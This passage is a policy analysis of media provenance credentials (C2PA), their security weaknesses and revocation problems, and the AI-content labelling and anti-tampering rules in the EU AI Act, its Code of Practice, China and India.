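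According to the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), the signer is usually the company whose hardware or software made the record, not the photographer. A valid signature on the rally picture is therefore evidence of which tool made the record, but not of who held the camera. Human rights groups worry about the working group's optional extension, which lets a named person or organisation add proof of identity.

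Because platforms often discard credentials, the standard also allows a "soft binding", an invisible watermark or a fingerprint that leads back to a stored copy of the record. C2PA's guidance gives the example of a citizen journalist, Alice, who films civil unrest and stores her credential in a repository that news organisations share. Years later a man strips the credential, attaches his own and passes the video off as new. A suspicious news producer looks up the fingerprint, finds Alice's older record and rejects the video. The check works only if Alice stored her record and the producer thinks to look for it.

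### What a check can establish

Verifying software, which C2PA calls a validator, can find a fault in any part of the credential.

| Fault | What the software should conclude |
|---|---|
| The file has no credential | The origin is unknown |
| The record breaks the format or lacks a compulsory part | The credential is not well-formed |
| Someone changed the claim or an assertion after signing | The credential is invalid |
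| Someone changed the picture after signing | The credential doesn't match this file |
| The certificate's issuer is not on the trust list | The record is intact but the signer is unknown |
| The certificate has expired, and no trusted time-stamp shows that the signing came earlier | The credential is invalid |
| The issuer had revoked the certificate before the signing | The signature is not trustworthy |

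If a picture passes every check, its record is intact and comes from an accepted signer, but *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that these checks cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security study, found that C2PA doesn't reliably deliver even this much. The team, which included a researcher from the US National Security Agency, examined the specifications, several validators and the certification programme. They also altered signed files to see what the software reported.

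One weakness is that the hash skips some parts of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored a photograph's location in one of these parts, so the researchers could insert a false location, and a validator displayed it without a warning. C2PA allows these gaps so that people can remove sensitive details later, but the researchers think additional signatures would serve that purpose better. The researchers could also replace a picture's trusted time-stamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. This flaw matters to a newsroom that compares the dates on two rival credentials, as in Alice's case.

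Some credentials also stop working with age. An image that the Arizona Secretary of State's office signed in a pilot project passed validation in January 2025, but the same file failed a year later. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. C2PA's remedy is a trusted time-stamp, which proves that the file was signed before the certificate expired. Someone can add the time-stamp after signing if the certificate is still valid. This would have prevented this kind of failure, but somebody has to remember to do it.

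Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The standard adopted some of their suggestions in its January 2026 version and none of the rest in its April version. Their evidence is strong because they show working forgeries, and it is a reason not to write a law that presumes a picture's history is accurate whenever it passes validation.

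### Who decides whose signature counts

In C2PA's early years, an interim list determined which signers its public checking site, Verify, recognised. C2PA replaced the list with a formal conformance programme, which it soft-launched in June 2025. *Raising the bar for trust*, published by the Adobe-founded Content Authenticity Initiative, compares the programme to those that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, so no new signers can join.

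The programme covers makers of tools that create credentials, makers of validators, and certificate authorities. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA and submit diagrams and documents about their product. C2PA puts successful products on a public list, and a maker can obtain a signing certificate from an authority on the trust list only after its product is listed. C2PA charges nothing for the specification and doesn't require membership, but the authorities set their own prices for certificates.

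Each certificate also records an assurance level, currently 1 or 2, which indicates how confident a viewer can be that the product signs only what it should. A product's design sets the highest level it can reach, and an individual device may get a lower one. A law could use these levels, for example by accepting only level 2 credentials as evidence in court, though few people would ever see the level.

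C2PA describes its products as vetted. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the vetting relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines how the product works or reads its source code. Both can be true, since C2PA can vet a company's documents without testing its camera. The EU's CE marking also relies mostly on companies checking themselves, but unlike C2PA's vetting, it is backed by government inspectors.

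The trust list names certificate authorities, not camera makers or newspapers, so C2PA can't remove a dishonest newspaper from it. The authority that issued a signer's certificate can revoke that certificate. C2PA could also drop a product from its list of products, which would cut off new certificates, or drop the authority from the trust list, which would hurt all its other customers. According to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of a talk about the programme, C2PA's Steering Committee governs the programme, a task force runs it, and the agreements with participants cover disputes.

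C2PA explains on its programme page and in its FAQs how a company can join, but not what would get it removed. Breaking the specification, the security requirements or the rules for certificate authorities would presumably be grounds for removal, because the programme requires participants to follow all of them. A company presumably would not be removed for signing accurate records of staged photographs, because C2PA does not judge whether content is true.

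Private rules like these are adequate while the worst penalty is a warning on a checking site, but not if a law made it an offence to sign or show a credential without authorisation, because an industry committee would then decide who was breaking the law. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all take part in C2PA, and they sell or run many of the products concerned. Before attaching penalties to the list, a government would need published grounds for removal, notice to the company, and an appeal to someone outside C2PA.

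### Nikon's certificates

Nikon gave the system its first serious public test. In late August 2025 it released an update for its Z6III camera that added Content Credentials, as part of a service aimed mainly at media organisations. On 4 September, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera's mode for combining several exposures into one image wrongly signed the result even if part of it came from a source without a credential. Nikon had labelled the feature a beta.

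Nikon suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. By 22 September, Adam Horshack, the camera owner who had found the fault, had obtained a valid Nikon signature on a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon promised to revoke every certificate it had issued. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November, so the step that mattered to viewers came two to three months after the suspension.

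C2PA says in its FAQs that faking a credential is "an infeasible task with today's technology" because it would require breaking modern cryptography. Horshack got a genuine key to sign a false record without breaking any cryptography, much as an impostor might persuade a careless clerk to stamp a medic's armlet.

Revocation did little for people who came across the forged images. Golaszewski and colleagues ran a forged image through two conforming validators after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The standard makes the revocation check optional, so a validator can skip it and still conform. heise online's *Photo news* agreed with PetaPixel that Nikon could not solve the problem alone, because other checking sites kept accepting the images.

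Stricter checking would not have solved the whole problem either. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a time-stamp can show that a signature is good because the certificate was valid on the day of signing, even if the issuer later revoked it. This protects an honest photographer whose camera maker later has a security problem. But Horshack also signed his pug image before the revocation, so a forgery like it would pass if it had a trusted time-stamp. Backdating the revocation to the release of the update would catch the forgeries, but it would also invalidate every honest picture signed in the same weeks. Nikon had no obvious way to separate the forgeries from the honest pictures, since the signatures on both were genuine.

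A law modelled on the ban on misusing the red cross would apply whatever the purpose, so it would penalise Horshack, who signed a fake picture with a Nikon certificate, and Golaszewski's team, who forged locations and dates. They did so to expose faults that a forger could have exploited secretly. Any offence of forging credentials would need to either require intent to deceive or clearly exempt security research. Companies such as Nikon need a separate rule that sets a deadline for revoking certificates after they learn of a fault. Validators need a duty to check whether a certificate has been revoked and tell the viewer if it has.

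### The European Union's trust mark

European law already provides for a list similar to C2PA's, but backed by a public authority. The 2014 eIDAS regulation governs companies that provide electronic signatures, seals (signatures by organisations), time-stamps and similar services. C2PA cites the EU's trusted list as a precedent for its own.

A company that wants "qualified" status must pay for an audit by an accredited assessor and apply to a supervisory body in its country. If the body approves, the state adds the company to its national trusted list. The company may then display the EU's padlock trust mark for its qualified services. Its website must link to the list so that visitors can check the claim. Assessors repeat the audit at least every two years. If the company fails to correct a breach, the supervisory body can withdraw its status.

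The regulation also addresses several of the problems in the Nikon case. A qualified provider must publish a revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request, and must let anyone check a certificate's status for free, even after it expires. The provider is liable for damage it causes by intentionally or negligently breaching its duties, and must prove that it was not at fault. In return, courts presume that data under a qualified seal is intact and comes from the named source, unless someone proves otherwise.

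The trust mark has emblem-like protection, since only providers on the list may use it. A trader who displayed it falsely to consumers would probably also break the EU's general ban on unauthorised trust marks. But the mark describes the company that issues certificates and is not evidence that a photograph is accurate. A newspaper could put a qualified seal on a staged picture, and a court would presume only that the newspaper sealed it.

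C2PA chose to build its own list, saying it needed to control who could issue certificates for this purpose. A C2PA validator may therefore treat a French publisher with a qualified seal as an unknown signer, unless the publisher's certificate authority is also on C2PA's list. A law that recognised both lists would spare publishers from buying two certificates. Lawmakers outside Europe might still hesitate to copy the state-run model, because a government that keeps the list can refuse a certificate authority that serves its critics. A private body in another country is harder for a government to control. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) mentions a similar worry from a report by the human rights organisation WITNESS, that a government could keep someone out of a role in verifying content because of their politics.

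### The "cr" icon

The EU trust mark has a legal definition, a list of authorised users and a public body that can take it away. The public framework for the "cr" icon is much less developed. According to C2PA's FAQs, the specification is available under a royalty-free licence, but a licence to build software from a specification does not normally include the right to display a logo. C2PA does not explain in its FAQs or on its programme page who owns the icon, whether it is a registered trademark or certification mark, or what penalty a licence sets for misuse. Anyone drafting a law to protect the icon would have to settle those points first, because they determine who could already sue.

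If C2PA holds the icon as an ordinary trademark, it can act against a company that shows a lookalike on competing software, but it would have a weak case against a private person who pastes the icon onto a fake photograph as a joke or for propaganda. A certification mark would fit better, because the standard is public and C2PA doesn't sell cameras or editing software itself, although its members do. But the owner of an American certification mark must control its use, and a rival could cite the lack of technical testing as a sign that C2PA doesn't. If nobody has registered the icon, its protection depends on general rules against misleading the public.

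A "cr" icon pasted into a picture has no record behind it, so a law could allow only software that has checked a credential to display the icon, and prohibit putting it inside the picture. Platforms could comply easily because they control their own screens, and an investigator could quickly see whether somebody had broken the rule.

### When the record exposes its maker

WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video, has taken part in C2PA's work and supports credentials in principle. In July 2026 it launched a report in Geneva, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, the report uses seven scenarios to explore how provenance technology could reveal identities and help governments watch people.

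Masnick (2026), a writer on technology policy, quotes one of them at length in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. During installation she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports, through the optional identity extension, and the setting to turn this off is in a panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file includes her name.

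The filmmaker is hypothetical, and her exposure depends on a software company choosing a bad default. C2PA's FAQs say it left personal attribution out of the core standard to protect privacy. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, written for the first version of the standard, adds that no workflow requires sensitive information and that signers can stay anonymous or use a pseudonym. These answers put the responsibility on whoever makes the software. The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, replies that real products may override C2PA's privacy guidance, which is what happens to the filmmaker.

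Removing names would not remove the risk. WITNESS also describes a state that collects credentials from a repository and uses their places, times and device numbers to map an activist photographer's movements over months, even though no single record is sensitive. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) sets out ways for a signer to remain pseudonymous or anonymous, using the example of a photographer who documents abuses. The better these methods hide which device signed a picture, the harder it may be to revoke one stolen key without affecting the others.

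People who check credentials can leave traces too. C2PA's approved method of checking for revocation involves asking the certificate authority about a particular certificate, which reveals what the viewer is looking at. C2PA made these checks optional partly for this reason. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that a validator could instead download a complete list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but the standard forbids that method. The designers of the Red Cross's digital emblem faced the same difficulty and made undetectable checking a requirement, so C2PA seems to have given up more security than it needed to for privacy.

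Masnick worries more about compulsion. WITNESS observes that a government could make journalists register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, without any change to the standard. Masnick thinks that once provenance marks are mandatory, identity requirements will almost inevitably follow, because legislators already demand proof of age or identity elsewhere online. His prediction could be wrong. A legislature that shared this worry could forbid anyone to require a name in a credential, but the governments that most alarm WITNESS are the least likely to do so.

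A duty not to remove credentials would make the filmmaker's position worse. At present, if she realises that her name is in the credential, she can delete the credential or send a screen recording instead. C2PA advises against removing a credential completely, but accepts that a publisher may want to replace the capture and editing details with its own. It also lets people redact individual assertions, but the new claim then records the redaction, which could attract the attention she is trying to avoid. Under a blanket ban on removal, protecting herself might be an offence. A duty on platforms to preserve every credential would also make her name available to every viewer.

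A narrower rule could leave her alone, because her footage contains no AI. It would prohibit people from removing or falsifying the statement that AI generated or altered the content, if they intend to deceive. People could still delete names, places, times and device numbers. Platforms would have to preserve the AI statement and let the uploader decide about the rest. That still wouldn't help someone who doesn't know the file contains her name. The company that made her software could have prevented the problem by leaving the identity extension off until she chose to use it, and the law would do better to require the company to do so.

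## The European Union's AI labels and icon

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act has required AI companies to record that AI generated or altered the content. A provenance credential can also contain a name, a place and a device number, but Article 50 does not require these details. The filmmaker who wanted to stay anonymous would not have to record anything, because she shot her footage without AI.

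### Marks from providers, labels from deployers

Article 50 gives different duties to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names, and to deployers, who use those systems professionally. If an advertising agency uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a politician at a rally that never happened, the generator's provider must mark the file in a form that software can read and give people a way to detect the mark. The agency must add a label that people can see without software, no later than when they first see the picture. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the agency cannot rely on the generator's hidden mark, because viewers would not notice it.

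The picture needs a label because it is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video that AI made or altered, that resembles something "existing", such as a person, place or event, and that people would wrongly take for genuine or true. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so an invented but realistic person counts. It doesn't matter whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone. A synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating the staff is a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

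The rule on text is much narrower. Deployers must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. For example, a weather institute must label an AI-written storm warning that nobody checked. The rule does not cover AI-written fantasy novels, so readers who want to know whether a person wrote a novel still depend on seals such as the Authors Guild's.

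### What falls outside the duties

| Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Provider's machine-readable mark | Standard editing, such as spelling correction or noise removal; changes that do not substantially alter the original; systems that the law authorises for fighting crime |
| Deployer's label on deepfakes | Purely personal use; uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a notice that does not spoil them |
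| Deployer's label on public-interest text | Purely personal use; uses that the law authorises for fighting crime; text with human review and editorial responsibility |

These exceptions would probably cover using AI to erase a paper cup from the rally photograph. The Commission treats removing dust spots as standard editing, and says that removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor a change to create a deepfake. Erasing a protester's placard would be different, because it changes what the picture means. The Commission also exempts synthetic voices that let people with disabilities communicate, because the speaker's words stay the same.

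The exception for personal use matters most for the spread of fakes. The Commission says it covers people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. If a private individual had made the Sora clip of the pepper-sprayed protester, Article 50 would not have required a label. People who regularly earn money from their posts count as professionals and must label deepfakes, but it may be hard to find out whether an anonymous account makes money.

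Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require it, so the platforms that failed to label AI posts in Indicator's audits would not have broken Article 50. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and its list of possible measures includes prominent markings on deepfakes. This gives regulators some leverage, but it does not create a general duty to keep credentials.

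### Fines and dates

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Meta had revenue of $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. At that rate, 3 percent of its annual revenue would be about $6.8 billion. France's basic fine for misusing the red cross emblem is much smaller, but it applies to anyone, while the AI Act's fines apply only to companies and professionals who should have marked or labelled their own output.

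Providers whose systems were already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Deployers had no transition period and had to label new deepfakes from August. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before then.

The marking duty never applied to Sora because OpenAI had released it before August and was due to switch off its last working part before the transition ended. Clips that people had already downloaded need no labels.

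### Two layers of marking

The Act does not specify which marks to use. Six independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary guide, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The guide, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), generally requires the companies that sign it to mark images, audio and video twice, because no single technique is yet good enough. One mark is digitally signed metadata, which a provenance credential could supply. The other is an imperceptible watermark, which is more likely to survive when a platform discards the metadata. Plain text has nowhere to keep metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

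Signatories must also offer a free detector. It must be open to the public if their content may reach the general public, but companies may restrict detectors for watermarked text to experts because those detectors are less reliable. A company may keep a submitted file only while it runs the check. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a public signal in the file that identifies which detector to use. OpenAI did not offer the public a detector for Sora's videos, but signatories must now provide one for their current systems.

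A signatory that closes a product and withdraws its detector must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still identify old content. The detector must also be able to return a signed result with a hash of the file and the time of the check. A fact-checker could then prove that a fake had a mark when it was tested, even if every copy online later lost it. This resembles the "proof of presence" that the designers of the Red Cross's digital emblem are still developing.

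### Removing a mark is mostly a breach of contract

The Code's signatories must state in their terms of use or documentation that people may not intentionally remove or tamper with metadata marks. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that signatories cannot guarantee that people will comply. Providers of open-source systems only have to mention the rule as good practice.

A customer who strips the credential from a generated picture has usually broken a contract with the provider. The provider can close the account, but it will struggle to show a loss if it sues for damages. A stranger who downloads the same picture and strips the credential has probably not agreed to the provider's terms. The Code requires providers to forbid customers to remove metadata but not watermarks, though providers may choose to forbid both.

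The ban has exceptions for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research, which would protect people who test credentials for flaws. The Code does not mention journalists who strip a credential to protect a source, though they could argue that their purpose is legitimate. Signatories must also try to preserve marks. If an AFP picture editor puts a photograph with a credential into a signatory's AI tool, the tool should keep the credential where technically possible.

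Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools for getting around machine-readable marks. This stops an AI company from undermining its own marks, but it does not bind the people who ran the Sora removal sites, because they never signed. Even a signatory could offer a tool that only erases visible logos, because the promise covers only machine-readable marks.

Article 50 does not fill these gaps. The Commission's Guidelines mention attacks on marks only to explain that a provider's marks must withstand them. Someone who removes the mark from another person's video does not breach Article 50. An advertising agency that removes the label from its own deepfake does breach it, but only because the agency has failed to disclose the deepfake.

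Member states could add their own offences. The Guidelines refer to national criminal law only in general terms and give no example of a country that punishes tampering with a mark. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause someone unjust harm by spreading, without their consent, AI-falsified images, videos or voices that could pass as genuine. The crime requires harm to a person, whether or not anyone tampered with a mark, so somebody who stripped the watermark from a synthetic video of a flood would probably not be guilty if the video harmed nobody in particular.

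### Genuine content with an AI label

The Guidelines do not cover genuine content mislabelled as AI-generated. Article 50 requires people to disclose AI content but does not forbid them to label genuine content as AI-generated. If someone put an "AI generated" notice on a witness's video of police violence, the witness would probably have to rely on defamation law or the platform's complaints procedure.

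The Code addresses false marks only indirectly. Providers must test whether an attacker could copy a mark onto other content, and must measure how often their detectors make mistakes. These duties should make false marks rarer, but they fall on the company whose watermark was copied, and the forger faces no penalty.

Deployers who sign the Code must review well-founded reports of incorrect labels and correct any breach of the labelling duty. A newspaper that mistakenly labelled its own genuine photograph would presumably remove the label anyway, but it is unclear whether the Code obliges it to, since an unnecessary label does not obviously breach a duty to label deepfakes. The Code would not have helped Pete Souza, whose real photograph Meta labelled "Made with AI", because Meta was acting as a platform and has signed only the section for providers.

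### An icon that anyone may use

Deployers can label deepfakes with an icon developed by the AI Office, the Commission's department for the AI Act. It comes in three versions: "AI" with the word "generated", "AI" with "modified", and a basic version with only "AI", so that deployers can add their own text.

The developers tested how noticeable, understandable and trustworthy people in several member states found the designs. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, people noticed all the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" scored significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The Code includes no sample size or scores, though it includes a commitment to publish the study. The result is plausible, but it doesn't show how well the icon works in a crowded feed, where viewers missed even Sora's moving cloud.

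The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* states that using the icon is optional and does not prove that a deployer has complied with the law. The icon is useful only if people notice it. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) gives examples of failures, including a barely visible icon and a label that appears for only a second. Signatories must show their label at the start of a video and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks.

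Anyone may use the icon free of charge and without crediting the Commission. The Code has rules about where signatories should place the icon, but no terms against misuse and no penalty for putting it on a genuine photograph. It does not mention a trademark registration or notification of the icon as an official sign under the Paris Convention, so people who download the icon cannot tell from the Code whether it has legal protection.

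Use of the icon is unrestricted because the EU wants everyone who publishes a deepfake to label it. The red cross, by contrast, is useful because few people may display it. A permit requirement would punish honest deployers for labelling their work. Applying the EU's ban on unauthorised trust marks would also make little sense, because nobody needs authorisation to use the icon.

The law also does not require a single design. Deployers may use an equivalent label with the capital letters "AI" as its main element, in a different colour or typeface. They may use another language where national language law requires it, and the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, offers a set of icons in Slovene. Imitating the EU icon is a lawful way to comply with the AI Act, whereas the Geneva Conventions prohibit imitations of the red cross. If a law protected only the Commission's three designs, a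 forger could still use a different label that viewers understood just as well.

### The rules for the EU flag

The Commission has previously set conditions on the use of another free sign, the circle of twelve gold stars on blue. It was first the emblem of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, and a 2012 agreement between the two bodies governs its use by outsiders. Anyone may display it without asking, even commercially, but not in a way that wrongly suggests a link with the institutions or their approval. The agreement also excludes uses that are unlawful or incompatible with either organisation's aims. Permission to display the emblem does not include the right to register it as a trademark.

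A bakery may therefore print the stars on a cake box, but a laboratory may not use them to suggest that the EU has approved its tests. The agreement does not make misuse a crime, so the institutions have to pursue it under other laws. But it does give them a published rule to cite, and the Code provides no such rule for the icon.

The Commission could publish similar terms for the icon that forbid knowingly putting it on content that AI neither made nor altered. Honest users could still label their work, and the Commission would have grounds to object to false uses of it. But the terms would cover only the official design, so a forger could avoid them by typing "AI" on the picture instead. A rule against false AI labels in any form would have to come from a legislature.

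### Whether the label stigmatises

Critics of simple AI labels say the labels inform too little and cast suspicion on legitimate work. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that a generic "AI-generated" label often leads people to misunderstand how the content was made, and wants labels to show the degree of AI involvement. Stigma is a plausible worry for publishers. PPC Land cites a 2025 study by the advertising company Raptive in which readers' trust fell by half where AI content was involved.

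An earlier draft of the Code had a common classification that separated AI-assisted content from fully AI-generated content. The law firm Freshfields notes that the final version dropped it. The icons labelled "generated" and "modified" keep part of the distinction, but "modified" covers a wide range of edits. The Commission's own examples are a photograph of an empty flat furnished with AI and a photograph in which a face has been replaced with a politician's, so an estate agent who honestly discloses an edit uses the same icon as a propagandist.

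Bontcheva and colleagues reply that the label tells people about content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. This describes the label's meaning correctly, but it does not show how people react to it. The developers asked about trust in their user tests, so the full results, when published, could show whether the icon makes viewers doubt honest content. The Code also encourages deployers to say exactly what AI changed. A label such as "furniture added with AI" would spare the estate agent most of the suspicion and take almost no effort.

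Meta signed the Code but made a different objection, warning against a growing number of labels "overwhelming people" and adding to the complexity of regulation, according to PPC Land. Google also raised the concern about complexity. Both companies have an interest in lighter rules, but the worry about too many labels is also a reason to adopt a single common icon.

The more an AI label reduces trust, the more damage someone can do by falsely putting one on a rival's photograph. Evidence that the EU icon reduces trust would therefore strengthen the case for punishing its misuse.

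### Signatories and enforcement so far

The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image company Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 50. They have to show that their own measures are adequate, and they can expect more requests for information.

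The deployers that signed include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, several Greek news sites and many advertising agencies. These organisations have reputations to protect and were probably unlikely to publish deceptive deepfakes anyway. Their signing shows that they intend to label their content, but it is weak evidence of how people who mean to deceive will behave.

No fine under Article 50 seems to have become public in its first four months. This is unsurprising, since the transition period for existing generators ended only on 2 December. National market surveillance authorities, which check products for compliance with EU law, handle most cases. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which include the best-known chatbots and image generators. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the rules may complain, and the authorities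 can also act without a complaint.

An authority that receives a complaint about an unmarked AI video will first have to find out why the mark is missing. The provider may never have added one, which is a breach, or somebody may have removed it later. Testing the generator would show whether it marks its output now, but not whether it did when the video was made. If the provider can show that it marked the file, and the person who posted the video was acting privately, the authority has nobody to fine under Article 50.

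## China and India: rules against tampering with AI labels

Since 1 September 2025, China has prohibited people from maliciously removing the mark from someone else's AI-generated video, which the EU's AI Act does not prohibit. India's February 2026 rules prohibit online platforms from letting anyone remove an AI label. A platform that breaks them can lose its legal immunity for what its users post.

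### Visible and embedded labels in China

Four Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the labelling measures. According to the unofficial English translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), they cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and provide for both a disclosure label and a record in the file's metadata, which ordinary viewers do not notice. The record gives the content's attributes, the name or code of the company whose service made it, and a reference number.

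The visible label is compulsory only for services that might confuse people, according to *Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners of the 2022 rules that the measures build on. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters content.

The details are in a mandatory national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), which took effect on the same day as the measures. A mandatory standard has almost the same authority as a law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

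Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, explained some of the design choices in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. For text, the label can be a small "AI" modelled on the "TM" trademark sign. For audio, it can be the short rhythm of "AI" in Morse code. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks, because many smaller websites lack the skill to add them.

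Suppose someone uses a Chinese AI app to make a video of a rally that never happened. The app must add both labels, and the downloaded file must still have the visible one. When the user posts the video, they must declare that AI made it. The platform must also check the metadata, and what it finds determines the notice it shows:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| The metadata identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
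| The metadata has no such record, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither of these, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated |

The platform then adds its own name or code to the metadata. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate AI content and, if so, check their labelling documents.

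Forgers could exploit the rule in the first row of the table. If somebody writes an AI record into the metadata of a genuine video, the platform has to tell viewers that AI made it. A digital signature on the record would expose the forgery, but Yu says the standard only reserves fields for security protection and lets companies choose how to protect their labels. The record also keeps the details of only the latest platform, to save money, so an investigator cannot use it to trace a file through earlier platforms, as a chain of Content Credentials might allow.

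In China, users may ask a provider for a copy without a visible label. The provider must first explain the user's labelling duties in the service agreement, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. When a Sora video had no label, outsiders could not tell whether it had been issued that way or someone had removed the label. The Chinese logs could show which had happened, if someone asks for them before the provider deletes them.

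### What Article 10 prohibits

Article 10 applies to every organisation and individual, including people who post as a hobby, who are exempt from the EU's labelling duty. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the labels, or provide tools or services for doing so. The article also bans harming other people's lawful rights and interests through improper labelling.

These lines cover more misuses of Sora's watermark than any of the European rules do. They would apply to a Chinese website that erased logos, a user who covered a logo with a caption, and someone who forged an AI label on real footage. If somebody labelled a witness's genuine video as AI, the witness could also rely on the words about improper labelling, which do not mention malice but do require harm to somebody's rights.

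The measures do not define "maliciously", but the word presumably excludes a company whose software discards metadata by accident, and probably a researcher who breaks a label to test it. The measures contain no express exception for research or journalism, however, so anyone with a good reason to remove a label depends on an official's view of their motives. Emblem law avoids this uncertainty by banning unauthorised display whatever its purpose, but that works only because few people have any reason to display a red cross.

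Article 10 is also limited to the AI labels that the measures provide for, so stripping the provenance credential from AFP's genuine rally photograph would not breach it. A Chinese court has used copyright law against the removal of another kind of mark. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* describes a case in which a man named Li made a picture with an AI image generator, and another user published it without Li's signature watermark. The Beijing Internet Court held that removing the signature infringed Li's right to be credited as the author, and ordered an apology and compensation.

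### Penalties that come from other laws

The Chinese measures set no fines or prison terms, including for forging an AI label. Article 13 leaves violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, which apply other relevant laws and rules. French law, by contrast, sets a maximum penalty for misusing the red cross.

In April 2026 the CAC penalised three products of ByteDance, which owns Douyin, China's version of TikTok, for failing to label AI-generated content. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the CAC relied on the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 rules on generative AI as well as the labelling measures. Reuters reports that the authorities summoned and warned those responsible, ordered corrections and imposed penalties, but gave no details of the penalties.

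According to HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026), a small developer in Sichuan ran a small program inside the messaging app WeChat that offered AI chat and images. The developer had added no visible or embedded labels, and exported files had no visible label either. The regulator ordered the program offline. But the developer had also skipped a compulsory security assessment, so it's unclear whether missing labels alone would have led to the order.

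Chinese police don't need the labelling rules to punish people who spread AI fakes. The OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes people in Gansu and Henan who spread invented reports of war and disasters. Police issued warnings and administrative penalties and deleted the content. The offence was spreading false information, so an accurate AI label might not have protected these people if viewers had still believed the story.

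### Whom the regulator has caught

The CAC first acted against mobile apps that failed to label content, on 25 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, describes a February 2026 action as the first major enforcement action that the authorities had disclosed. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items.

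If all the items came from those accounts, each account posted about 40 on average, which would suggest that the campaign mostly caught busy accounts, not people who forgot a label once. The violations included fabricated stories and impersonation of public figures, but the CAC did not say how many accounts set out to deceive people and how many just left off the label.

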